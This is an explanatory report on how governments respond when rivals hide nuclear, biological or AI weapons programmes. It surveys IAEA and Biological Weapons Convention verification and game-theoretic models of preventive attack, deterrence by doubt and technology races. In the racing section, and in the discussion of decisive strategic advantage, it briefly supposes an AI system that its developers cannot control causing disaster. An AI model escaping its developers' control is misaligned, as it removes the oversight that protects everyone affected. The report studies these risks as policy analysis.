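# How states respond to a rival's secrecy about dangerous AI or bioweapon programmes

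## What states hide, what rivals see and how they can respond

States learn about each other's weapons partly from the scientific papers, official declarations and data they share and the inspections they allow. When a government cuts off this information, its rivals have to guess what it is doing and base their response on that guess. This problem has long existed with nuclear and biological weapons, and it now arises with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as well.

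Iran is a current case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has since refused access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. It also has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" and told the agency's board that inspectors had lost track of the stock for a year and a half, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. A rival government has to decide whether Iran is hiding a bomb programme, a stockpile buried under rubble, or only information that would help further airstrikes.

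Tehran's own account points to the last of these. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran refused to proceed with talks on monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring reverses cause and effect. Press TV is Iranian state media, but the fear of attack has some basis. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) records further strikes on nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026. However, a government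 protecting a bomb programme would give the same explanation.

### Kinds of secrecy

"Secrecy" covers at least three situations, and they leave a rival with different evidence.

Some programmes are secret from the start, so a rival never sees a shift from openness to secrecy. The Soviet Union began its biological weapons programme in the 1920s and was expanding it massively in 1972, when it signed the treaty banning such weapons. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes layers of classification and deception around the programme. The two historians rate American intelligence on Soviet biological work as thin before 1972 and "meager and often of dubious value" for most of the decade after.

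In a withdrawal from transparency, by contrast, a state ends openness that it used to allow. Russia did this under New START, then the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. The US State Department (2025) reported that Russia had refused American inspections since 2022 and had stopped sending data and notifications after announcing in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. Moscow said that it would still respect the treaty's central limits, but the Americans lost verification, the means by which states check that others keep an agreement. Because a withdrawal has a date, the rival can use what it could see before then as a baseline. A withdrawal also draws attention, so a state with something to hide may prefer to stay nominally open.

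A state that practises deliberate ambiguity tries to keep its rival unsure. In the late 1960s the US government ran a covert disinformation campaign which falsely implied to Moscow that America had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". Soviet officials may already have believed that the Americans had never given up such weapons, and the campaign may have strengthened that belief and so further encouraged the Soviet programme. The evidence for this effect is only suggestive, because the archives that would settle the question are closed.

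A real case can fit more than one of these categories. Iran's exclusion of inspectors counts as withdrawal, but its silence about the uranium might also count as ambiguity if its leaders think the doubt deters another attack.

### Reasons for secrecy

Private information is what a state knows about its own capability or intentions that its rival does not. States can have innocent reasons for keeping it private. Inspectors may be spies, or may pass on what they see to governments that employ spies. A map of a country's laboratories and bunkers would show an attacker what to target. Officials hide accidents, poor safety and expensive failures to avoid embarrassment. Some secrets are worth money, such as a drug company's production process or an AI company's training methods.

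The guilty reasons for secrecy are to break a treaty without being punished, to prepare a surprise, or to gain time until a programme is too far along for anyone to stop. States can also withhold information to gain bargaining power, a motive that fits neither group. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that Russia kept New START formally in place and made its own compliance depend on American concessions to gain leverage over US policy on Ukraine. On that reading, the withdrawal is little evidence that Russia was hiding a weapon.

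Of the innocent reasons for secrecy, the fear of exposing weak points deserves the most weight, because it can prevent an agreement that both sides want. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though both would save money. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and that often no level of monitoring does both. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that the information that confirms compliance can also give away other capabilities, or targets. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of guilt when an innocent state would also have had good reason to refuse.

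### How rivals can respond

A rival can respond in three ways or do nothing. Governments rarely announce which option they have chosen, so it matters how each one is defined.

| Response | Definition | What would count as observing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Any attempt to make the secretive state open up or stop, from private protest through sanctions to sabotage and attack | A demand, penalty or strike that its makers tie to access or to the suspected programme |
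| Arms racing | Starting or speeding up one's own programme because of a belief about what the rival has | A new or larger programme, plus minutes, budget papers or testimony showing that the rival was the reason |
| Mutual isolation | Answering closure with closure, by cutting exchange, trade, data or scientific contact | A cut in inspections, data, visas, exports or joint research that follows the rival's closure and cites it |
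| Doing nothing | Leaving policy unchanged despite suspicion | Evidence that leaders suspected a programme, considered it and took no step |

States combine these responses. The United States answered Russia's withdrawal from New START inspections with both mutual isolation and pressure. It stopped giving Moscow the locations of its deployed missiles and warheads, notifications on their status, and telemetry (flight data from missile tests), and it revoked Russian inspectors' visas, UPI (2023) reported. It kept giving notice of launches, as other agreements require. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) presented the restrictions as lawful countermeasures by a country still committed to the treaty, and officials stressed that they could reverse them. The stated purpose, which Lawfare quotes, was to "induce a breaching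 state to return to compliance". A fair test for pressure is whether the state offers to reopen if the other side does.

Some of the four responses are easier to see than others. Protests and sanctions are mostly public, but arms programmes and sabotage often stay secret for decades. Inaction may leave no trace, or archives may later show that the state did not know about its rival's programme. Any tally based on the public record will therefore overcount pressure and undercount the other responses. The order of events can also mislead. In Iran, the bombing came before the present closure, so the same strikes count both as a response to suspicion and as a cause of the secrecy that followed.

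### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of how suspicion between states reinforces itself. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he observed that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, which is the security dilemma. Bars on a homeowner's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but the navy that Britain needed to keep its sea lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any colony.

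One of the games he uses is the Stag Hunt, from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but any of them can desert to chase a rabbit. Suppose that each of two states can hold back or arm. Both like mutual restraint best, then being the only one armed, then both being armed, and last being unarmed against an armed rival. If these outcomes have the illustrative values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and p is the chance that the rival holds back, then restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. If the worst outcome is worth −5 instead of 1, the state should hold back only if p is above seven eighths, even though neither state gains more from arming than before.

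Secrecy affects p in this calculation, because a closed rival is harder to trust even when its reasons are innocent. The technology affects how bad the worst outcome is. Jervis thought this was the strongest driver of the dilemma, since a state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe "all but certain". In the terms used here, opponents were arguing for doing almost nothing and supporters for arms racing. They disagreed less about what the Soviets were doing than about how bad it would be to be wrong.

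Jervis argues that inspection helps when each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Inspection calms immediate worries and gives warning of trouble, but he acknowledges that it cannot show what a government will want in ten years.

He also distinguishes between rivals who arm out of fear and rivals who arm for gain. They require opposite treatment. Threats confirm a frightened state's fears and lead it to arm more, while concessions convince an expansionist state that expansion works. Statesmen have made both mistakes. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the new NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. Acheson knew his own side's intentions and assumed that Moscow knew them too. British governments of the 1930s made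 the opposite mistake when they took Hitler for a leader with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy.

Jervis argues that a state can sometimes tell whether a rival is peaceful or aggressive, if the weapons that protect a country differ from those that could attack another one. Peaceful states can then recognise each other by the weapons they buy, and they get early warning of aggressive ones. He admits that the signal is noisy, because aggressors need defences too and states underestimate how threatening they look to others. The test works badly for biology, because a laboratory studying a disease to protect soldiers handles the same organism as one developing it as a weapon.

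### What the Biological Weapons Convention requires

The main treaty in this field is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and has 189 parties. They undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful use, not to help anyone else get them, and to enforce the ban at home. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN disarmament office's guide, also lists rights to take part in the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and to withdraw if extraordinary events put a country's supreme interests at risk. The ban covers agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same work can be legal or a violation depending on its purpose.

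To reduce suspicion, the parties agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures. These cover high-risk laboratories and biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, publication policy, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. In 2024 a record 113 states filed them, or about 60 per cent of today's membership, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). States that do not file face no penalty, and no one verifies the declarations. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also point to doubts about the declarations' completeness and accuracy, the lack of analysis of them, and restricted access to many of the forms.

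A state that suspects another can request consultations under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. Rules from 1991 call for an informal meeting within 30 days of the request and a formal one within 60. *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the first multilateral use, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest over its territory. Each side had half an hour to present its case, and thirteen parties then sent written observations. After six months, the final report concluded that technical complexity and the passage of time had made a definite finding impossible. UNIDIR counts this as a procedural success, which is fair in that both governments got a hearing, but the process did not establish whether Cuba's accusation was true.

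Article VI goes further and lets a state complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" (United Nations, 2004), and parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. The Council has never opened one. In November 2022 Russia asked for a commission to investigate laboratories in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted for the proposal, which needed nine votes. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained, several of them because they saw no credible evidence (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint*, 2022). Any of the three opponents could have vetoed the proposal even if it had received nine votes, and any permanent member can likewise veto an investigation into a complaint against itself.

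The convention has no equivalent of the IAEA. It has no implementing organisation or inspectors, only a four-person support unit in Geneva that runs meetings and collects the forms. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention stopped in 2001. The current round, which CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) follows day by day, has one week of scheduled talks left, starting on 7 December 2026.

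No treaty comparable to the Biological Weapons Convention limits advanced AI. Governments have no agreed list of forbidden systems and no duty to declare their AI work to each other. A state that suspects a dangerous AI programme abroad cannot invoke a provision like the convention's Article V, which commits members to consult each other when problems arise.

### Nuclear, biological and AI programmes compared

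All three technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and military uses, but so are aircraft and rockets, which states have managed to limit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that dual use matters because it affects what rivals can learn. They examine how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspection has to be more intrusive the harder the uses are to tell apart, and it exposes more unrelated secrets the more deeply the technology is integrated.

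Nuclear programmes are the easiest of the three to watch. They need reactors or enrichment plants and a material that inspectors can weigh and test. A state can use a civilian programme as cover, but inspectors can measure how enriched its uranium is. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, for example, runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, far below what a bomb needs. Making the material for a bomb usually takes months or years, which gives rivals some time to act. Jervis points out that once both sides can retaliate after an attack, neither has a purely military reason to match every increase in the other's arsenal.

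Biological weapons are, in the Support Unit's words, "relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal". A programme can be hidden inside ordinary medical and agricultural research, and it needs no rare material that others could count. Speed also matters differently here, because being a year ahead in biology gives a state no obvious leverage over its rivals. The worry is that a hidden stock might exist at all, and that its victims would first learn of it from an outbreak.

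AI combines features of both. The data centres for the largest systems are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and use a great deal of power. But from outside, a building that serves paying customers looks the same as one that trains a military system, and the finished product is a file that someone can copy. Civilian work provides almost complete cover, because private companies do much of the leading work and the same model can write commercial software or look for flaws in a rival's networks. The largest uncertainty is how fast AI will advance. If AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. It might even become a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead of them. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. By Jervis's reasoning, though, a state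 waits for clear evidence only if it can survive a wrong guess, and officials who take the possibility seriously will doubt that their state could.

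## Models of suspicion and preventive attack

A government whose rival has become secretive has to judge how likely the rival is to be hiding a dangerous programme, and how high that likelihood must be to justify acting. Game theorists have modelled both judgements, mostly for nuclear weapons. The response they study most is preventive attack, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

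### What silence tells a rival

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why staying silent can lead others to assume the worst. Suppose ten people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, and each can prove their car's value at no cost. If nobody did, buyers would offer the average, $5,500, so the owners of the five best cars would gain by proving what theirs were worth. Buyers would then know that a silent seller had one of the five worst cars, and would offer the average of those, $3,000. The owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars would then prove their value too. This continues until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain from proof, and buyers assume that any silent seller has that car.

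The result for sellers applies to states only if a state without a secret programme can prove it has none without harming itself, and everyone knows this. Every such state would then invite inspectors in, and its rivals could treat a refusal as a confession. In practice, a government that proves one laboratory is clean still can't prove that it has no others, and admitting inspectors can expose military targets and commercial secrets. Since some innocent states therefore have reasons to stay silent, how strongly silence suggests guilt depends on how much more often guilty states stay silent than innocent ones.

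Suppose that 20 of 100 states resembling the suspected one have a secret programme, and that 90% of those 20 and 30% of the other 80 block outside scrutiny. Then 18 states with a programme and 24 without one block scrutiny, so the chance that a state blocking scrutiny has a programme is about 43% (18 of 42), up from 20%. Of the 58 states that stay open, two have a programme, or about 3%.

Suppose also that a completed programme would mean a loss of 10 for the rival, and that a strike, which always works, would mean a loss of 3. The expected loss from waiting is 10 times the chance of a programme, so the rival strikes whenever that chance is above 30%. At 43% it strikes, and although its reasoning is correct, about 57% of such strikes (24 in 42) hit a state with no programme.

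Whether the rival attacks depends on numbers that an intelligence service would struggle to estimate. If 53% of innocent states go dark instead of 30%, the rival's belief that a state that has gone dark is guilty falls just below 30%, and the rival holds back. If a strike works only half the time, the rival needs to be more than 60% sure. The share of innocent states that go dark is probably the hardest number to estimate, because outsiders can seldom confirm that a state that went dark was innocent.

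The example also treats secrecy as a fixed habit, but real governments choose whether to be secretive and whether to arm, knowing that others are watching.

### Why hidden arming leads to attack without proof

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a contest in which the suspected state (the "target") chooses whether to arm and the stronger state (the "deterrer") chooses whether to attack. In each of two periods, the states divide something worth 1, though either could fight over it instead.

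The target moves first and decides in secret whether to invest in new weapons, at a cost k. If it invests, the deterrer detects this with probability d. There are no false alarms, so a detection proves that the target invested, but the target may also have invested without being detected. The deterrer then either attacks or offers a division. This is its only chance to attack before any new weapons arrive in the second period. With those weapons, the target would do better in a war and could therefore demand more.

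The outcome depends on the discounted gain from arming, δ[w(1) − w(0)]. Here w(0) is the share the target could expect from a war with its present forces, w(1) is its share with the new weapons, and δ is the weight it puts on the future. Three comparisons settle what happens:

- If the gain is no larger than k, arming does not pay and the target leaves it alone.
- If the gain is larger than k but no larger than c, the value that a war would destroy, the target arms and the deterrer puts up with it.
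- If the gain is larger than both, what matters is the chance of getting away with it. The target stays unarmed as long as (1 − d) × δ[w(1) − w(0)] is no larger than k.

Under the third comparison, full transparency prevents war. When d is 1, the deterrer would see any dangerous investment and attack before the weapons arrived. The target knows this and doesn't invest, so the deterrer has no reason to attack. The model can also produce peace without restraint, since under the second comparison the target arms in full view.

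When detection is too weak, neither side can settle on a predictable policy. If the target never armed, the deterrer would trust clean reports, and the target would then gain by arming. If the target always armed, the deterrer would always attack, and the target would waste its money. In equilibrium, the target sometimes arms, and the deterrer sometimes attacks even after a clean report.

The table applies the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's online appendix to invented values of 0.4 for the discounted gain from arming, 0.2 for the cost of war and 0.1 for the cost of investment.

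| Chance of detecting an investment | Chance that the target arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a target that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | No wars |

Better detection makes war rarer and mistakes rarer still, as Debs and Monteiro prove for the general case. But in this example the chance of war falls only from 75% to 62% as detection rises from nothing to 70%, then drops to zero above a threshold. Arming becomes more common as detection rises towards that threshold, because a clean report is more reassuring and the target can exploit that. Withdrawing from transparency lowers detection, which corresponds to moving up the table. This may change little if detection was already poor, but it can end a stable peace if detection falls from just above the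 threshold to just below it.

The most surprising result is that when an attack prevents arming for longer, a larger share of attacks can hit a target that is not arming. In a longer version of the model, an attack stops the target from arming for N periods, after which it can try again. Suppose there is 50% detection, a discount factor of 0.9, a gain from arming of 0.05 per period, a war cost of 0.2 and an investment cost of 0.125. If an attack prevents arming for only one period, it isn't worthwhile, so the target arms and the deterrer does not attack. If it prevents arming for five periods, the target arms 54% of the time it has the chance, and 36% of attacks hit a target that is not arming. If it prevents arming for ten periods, the target arms only 22% of the time, but 70% of attacks hit a target that is not arming.

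A state will launch an attack with lasting effects on weaker suspicion, which frightens the target into arming less. But the deterrer still attacks just as often after a clean report, because it has to deter cheating, so a larger share of the states it attacks are innocent. In this example, attacks fall from 63% to 55% of opportunities, so more effective weapons do not necessarily lead to more war.

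The deterrer could instead offer the target concessions in return for staying unarmed. Debs and Monteiro find that such a bargain can fail even between very patient states. The concessions have to be large enough to outweigh the temptation to arm in secret. But the larger they are, the more the deterrer avoids giving up by attacking, which disarms the target for a while without any concessions.

In their model, the target has little reason to disclose anything, because the deterrer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers that are never better than what the target would get by fighting. In the simple two-period version, an unarmed target therefore does equally well in peace and in war. Only the deterrer loses from the uncertainty. Real governments have a lot to lose from being bombed, so their refusal to clear themselves of suspicion needs another explanation.

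### David Lake's objections

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The invaders found none of the weapons programmes used to justify the war. The political scientist David Lake, who had published his own analysis of the war, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He welcomed the model and agreed with much of it, but argued that it leaves out essential parts of the case.

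His first objection is that Saddam Hussein was addressing more than one audience. Saddam wanted Iran and a potentially rebellious Shia majority at home to remain unsure about his weapons, so he obscured the facts even as an American attack approached. The model has only two players and can produce a war without this motive. In the worked example, though, a second audience would raise the share of innocent states that choose secrecy, and a rival that took this into account would treat secrecy as weaker evidence of guilt. The objection leaves open why Washington gave this motive so little weight.

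Lake also doubts that there was much uncertainty. Everyone in the Bush administration, he writes, was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing such weapons. This is a more serious objection to the theory because it weakens the case for transparency as a remedy. If inspectors would find a hidden programme half the time, a clean inspection should lower a government's estimate of the chance of a programme from 50% to 33%, but from 95% only to about 90%. A government that was already certain would not change its estimate at all. UN inspectors returned to Iraq before the invasion, but this did not prevent it. That fits Lake's reading better than a model in which better information calms the stronger side, although the invasion also cut the inspections short.

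Lake's last objection is that the administration underestimated the costs of the war. A preventive war is rational only if it is effective enough and its costs are low enough, and he argues that the administration defined success as removing Saddam and ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. The model can represent this error. If the strike in the worked example costs 6 but the attacker believes it costs 3, the attacker strikes at 43% when it should wait for 60%. But the model does not explain the error, and Lake suspects that the administration avoided a realistic estimate because it would have reduced public support for the war. A rational model can therefore describe the decision correctly, given the leaders' beliefs, and still leave out the main cause of the war.

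### How suspicion grows with time

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the stronger state is unsure whether a programme exists. In practice, it often knows that one exists but not how close it is to success. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models this uncertainty by treating the arrival of a new weapon as partly a matter of luck. In the model, war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. Since governments have to act on expectations, they may attack a state that would never have got the weapon, or hold back and then face a large shift in power. Bas and Coe also found that the fear of a later war makes an earlier one more likely. They think the United States left the Soviet nuclear programme alone in the 1940s partly because it expected the Soviets to take much longer than they did.

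*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a weaker state that decides whether to run a programme and a rival that gets only patchy information about its progress. If the two have no deal, the rival watches until the weapon seems imminent, and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the rival finds out, so the same starting point can lead to a surprise weapon, a series of crises or a mistaken war.

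Silence becomes more alarming with time, as a simple example shows. Suppose a programme must clear two hurdles to produce a weapon. Each year it has a 30% chance of clearing the first or, if it has already done so, a 10% chance of clearing the second. The rival would notice a finished weapon but sees nothing before that. If no weapon has appeared, the rival should put the chance that the programme is past the first hurdle at 30% after one year, 63% after three and 79% after five. A government that would attack at 75% will therefore do so in the fifth year, although it has learned only that no weapon has appeared. One reliable report that the programme is still at the first hurdle would return the estimate to zero and end the crisis.

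If the first step is instead harder than the second, suspicion stops growing. With a 10% yearly chance of completing the first step and a 30% chance of completing the second, the estimated chance that the programme has reached the last step never exceeds a third. A programme that had reached this easier step would probably have finished by now, so the absence of a weapon is reassuring. A rival might wait for decades and never become sure enough to attack.

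Bas and Coe prove in the appendix to their model that once the weapon exists, the rival makes larger concessions and no war occurs. This gives the weaker state a strong reason to hide its progress until the weapon is complete. Earlier, it may have reason to show how little it has achieved, but only if others will believe it.

Bas and Coe also conclude that policies meant to stop proliferation, such as delaying a programme or monitoring it better, may encourage it instead. A government that thinks it has more time, or expects to see the last step coming, is more willing to wait, and while it waits the programme may succeed unnoticed. Better information can therefore prevent mistaken wars and still let more weapons through. Whether that is a good trade depends on which mistake would be worse. (Bas and Coe also report historical evidence that the progress of programmes, and intelligence estimates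 of it, explain most outcomes.)

### When doubt protects an unarmed state

In the models discussed so far, an unarmed state wants its rival to know that it is unarmed. But if the rival would attack any state that looked defenceless, an unarmed state is safer when the rival is unsure whether it has weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this case and finds that inspections can lead to more weapons.

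In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power can try to acquire advanced weapons, and the attempt may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who are perfectly reliable and cost almost nothing. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power is unarmed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces. There is also a small chance that the small power is what they call "crazy", meaning it might, for instance, share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can count its weapons but cannot tell whether it is crazy.

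Suppose the big power has a 40% chance of being a dove, a 40% chance of being an opportunist and a 20% chance of being a hawk. If it always learns whether the small power has weapons, the chance of attack is 60% for an unarmed state and 20% for an armed one. This is a powerful reason to arm, and in the cases that Baliga and Sjöström focus on, the small power always tries to. If the big power never learns, the chance of attack is the same whether or not the small power has weapons. Weapons then help only by reducing the damage from an attack, which may not be worth the expense. Baliga and Sjöström call the protection that an unarmed state gets from ambiguity "deterrence by doubt", and it can replace a weapons programme.

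Grossman and Milgrom's logic fails here for two reasons. The unarmed state keeps quiet because proof of its weakness would invite the opportunist to attack. The armed state also has reason to keep quiet, because showing its weapons could make the big power think it is crazy, and a crazy state with advanced weapons is worth attacking. A North Korean vice foreign minister once gave a similar reason for staying vague when he told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against the North if they reported that it already had nuclear weapons.

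When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity leaves every type of big power better off, including the opportunist, because the small power arms much less often. When weapons are cheaper, some opportunists would rather have the information that inspections provide. There can then be an equilibrium in which only these opportunists demand inspections, while hawks and doves send a softer message to discourage arming. Because the demand comes from a government that wants to know whether an attack would be safe, the small power responds by arming.

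Ambiguity also puts the small power at risk, because an opportunist that cannot see its weapons may attack by mistake. However, the big power gains nothing from allowing doubt if weapons are so expensive that an unarmed state would not buy them even under full inspection.

Debs and Monteiro find that transparency prevents arming, while Baliga and Sjöström find that it can cause arming. Two assumptions explain most of the difference. First, the stronger state in Debs and Monteiro's model can detect an investment before it produces anything, so it can punish the attempt. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors arrive after the attempt has succeeded or failed, and a state that has succeeded can show the result to deter an opportunist, which would attack a state it knew was not arming. Second, Debs and Monteiro's stronger state has no wish to attack such a target. Inspections are therefore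 most likely to keep the peace when they detect work early and come from a government that would leave an unarmed state alone.

### Why a weak state turns inspectors away

Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also endanger the inspected state. This problem can remain even when inspectors can catch work early. In the numerical version of Debs and Monteiro's model, peace required a 75% chance of detection. If inspections good enough to reach 75% would also show an enemy how to win quickly, and the inspected state can safely allow only enough inspection for a 50% chance, the two sides cannot agree on a level, even if both would prefer a verified peace.

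This explains why a weak state would want to keep inspectors out, but Schram (2020) argues in *When Deterrence Fails* that it does not explain why the state would risk refusing them when its enemy is strong enough to destroy it. His answer is that the weak state expects a response much milder than war. He calls this response "hassling", meaning limited force that slows a rival's programme, such as air strikes on particular sites, sabotage or cyberattacks. In 1998 the United States answered Iraq's obstruction of inspectors with four days of bombing. If Saddam expected a similar response, the risk of turning inspectors away again was tolerable.

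Suppose a weak state gains 2 from refusing inspectors but would lose 20 in a war and 1 in a limited strike. If its enemy can only go to war or do nothing, and would respond to a refusal with war 15% of the time, the state's expected loss from refusing is 3, so it lets the inspectors in. If the enemy acquires precise weapons, and would now respond to a refusal with a limited strike 50% of the time and war 5% of the time, the expected loss falls to 1.5. The state then refuses, and the enemy goes to war 5% of the time, whereas without the new weapons the state would have admitted inspectors and there would have been no war.

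In Schram's model, the weaker state decides how much to invest in something that would make it stronger. It doesn't know how good its opponent is at limited attacks, because some of the opponent's capabilities, such as an unused cyberweapon, are secret. Schram shows that improving these capabilities can hurt the stronger state in two ways. The improvement can embolden the weaker state, as in the example above. It can also make the stronger state more predictable, because if everyone knows that it has a good limited option, its threats to go to war lose credibility and the weaker state can work out how far to push. Schram proves that, for a broad class of models, these are the only two ways better tools for limited attack can leave the stronger state worse off.

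Schram accepts that limited attacks can stop a programme with much less damage than a war, but argues that the way opponents adjust in anticipation of them causes harm. The same adjustment could weaken proposals to deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. His account of Iraq is harder to test because it depends on what Saddam expected, and the 1998 bombing could equally have taught him that the Americans were willing to use force.

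### How the stronger side could reassure its rivals

A state that is pulling ahead can try to make its rivals less afraid of what it will do with its lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might reassure rivals about its advanced AI. They consider the possibility that this AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, though they regard this as speculative and cite work that finds it unlikely. A rival government might still fear for its country's survival and attack before the United States gained that advantage.

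Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean convincing rivals that the United States would not threaten their survival even if it could do so easily. A promise proves little because any state can make one, whatever its intentions. A costly signal is an act that others believe because it requires a sacrifice that a state with different intentions would not make. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to such signals, both of which come from the size of the prize.

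As power shifts, a penalty that would deter the United States from breaking a promise today may not deter a country that has outgrown its rivals. Public promises usually work because leaders who break them lose standing at home and abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments punish promise-breakers in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore them. The promise would hold only if the penalty were larger than everything an aggressive government could gain from dominance.

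The second obstacle is that intentions change. In standard models of signalling, a government is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. In practice, elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds. A rival might believe the present American government is sincere and still fear its successor, or fear what the same people would want once domination became easy. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy helps a little, because it keeps providing new evidence of a government's intentions.

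Spending money up front, whatever happens later, can show resolve in an ordinary crisis, but it cannot show restraint in this one. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained state from avoiding a preventive attack, because it also keeps its chance of dominating everyone. If avoiding the attack is worth 5 to the restrained state and 25 to the aggressive one, the aggressive state would match whatever the restrained state would spend to look harmless. The same is true of costs that a state commits itself to paying in the future regardless of what it does.

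Costs that depend on later behaviour are more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its word. This doesn't rely on voters' anger or foreign governments' ability to retaliate. However, the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and governments have almost no experience with such arrangements.

Patell and Guest also consider acts that would make domination impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. A country might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to help attack another state's sovereignty. Such a guarantee would completely remove rivals' fear if they were sure of it. However, developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, a harmless system might help to build a dangerous successor, and ordinary scientific advances could produce new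 weapons. Rivals would also need proof that the systems they knew about were safe and that there were no others. Showing that there were no others again means proving a negative, which any secrecy about AI development makes harder.

These difficulties are greatest when rivals are certain that the advantage is possible, that the United States will get it and that it will use it against them. Few governments are likely to be that certain. If a rival puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States would then get it at 60% and the chance that it would then abuse it at 50%, it sees a 15% risk of disaster. If the rival would attack at any risk above 10%, measures that lowered only the chance of abuse, from 50% to 30%, would be enough to prevent an attack, because the total risk would fall to 9%. The United States would not have to prove its good intentions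 beyond doubt. If the rival expected to catch up eventually, the reassurance would only have to last until then.

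## Models of racing when progress is hidden

A government that suspects a secret programme may speed up its own instead of attacking. Secrecy could make such a race more dangerous, because each side fears a lead it can't see, or less dangerous, because neither side learns how close the other is. The models in this section compare the strength of these two effects for technologies that could cause a disaster for everyone, such as an engineered pathogen that escapes or an AI system that its developers can't control. In most of them, haste makes a disaster more likely whoever wins.

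### Safety, speed and the odds of winning

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Each state has a research capability, x, which reflects factors such as its wealth and military budget. It also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner then uses the technology, which goes well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

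Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing. With enmity of 0.9, a safe victory by the rival is worth 0.1 to the loser, barely better than a disaster.

The better performer doesn't always win, because research involves luck. The chance that state i beats state j is

Pr(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

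where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how far a lead in performance settles the result. A lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when m is 1, and 88% of the time when m is 10.

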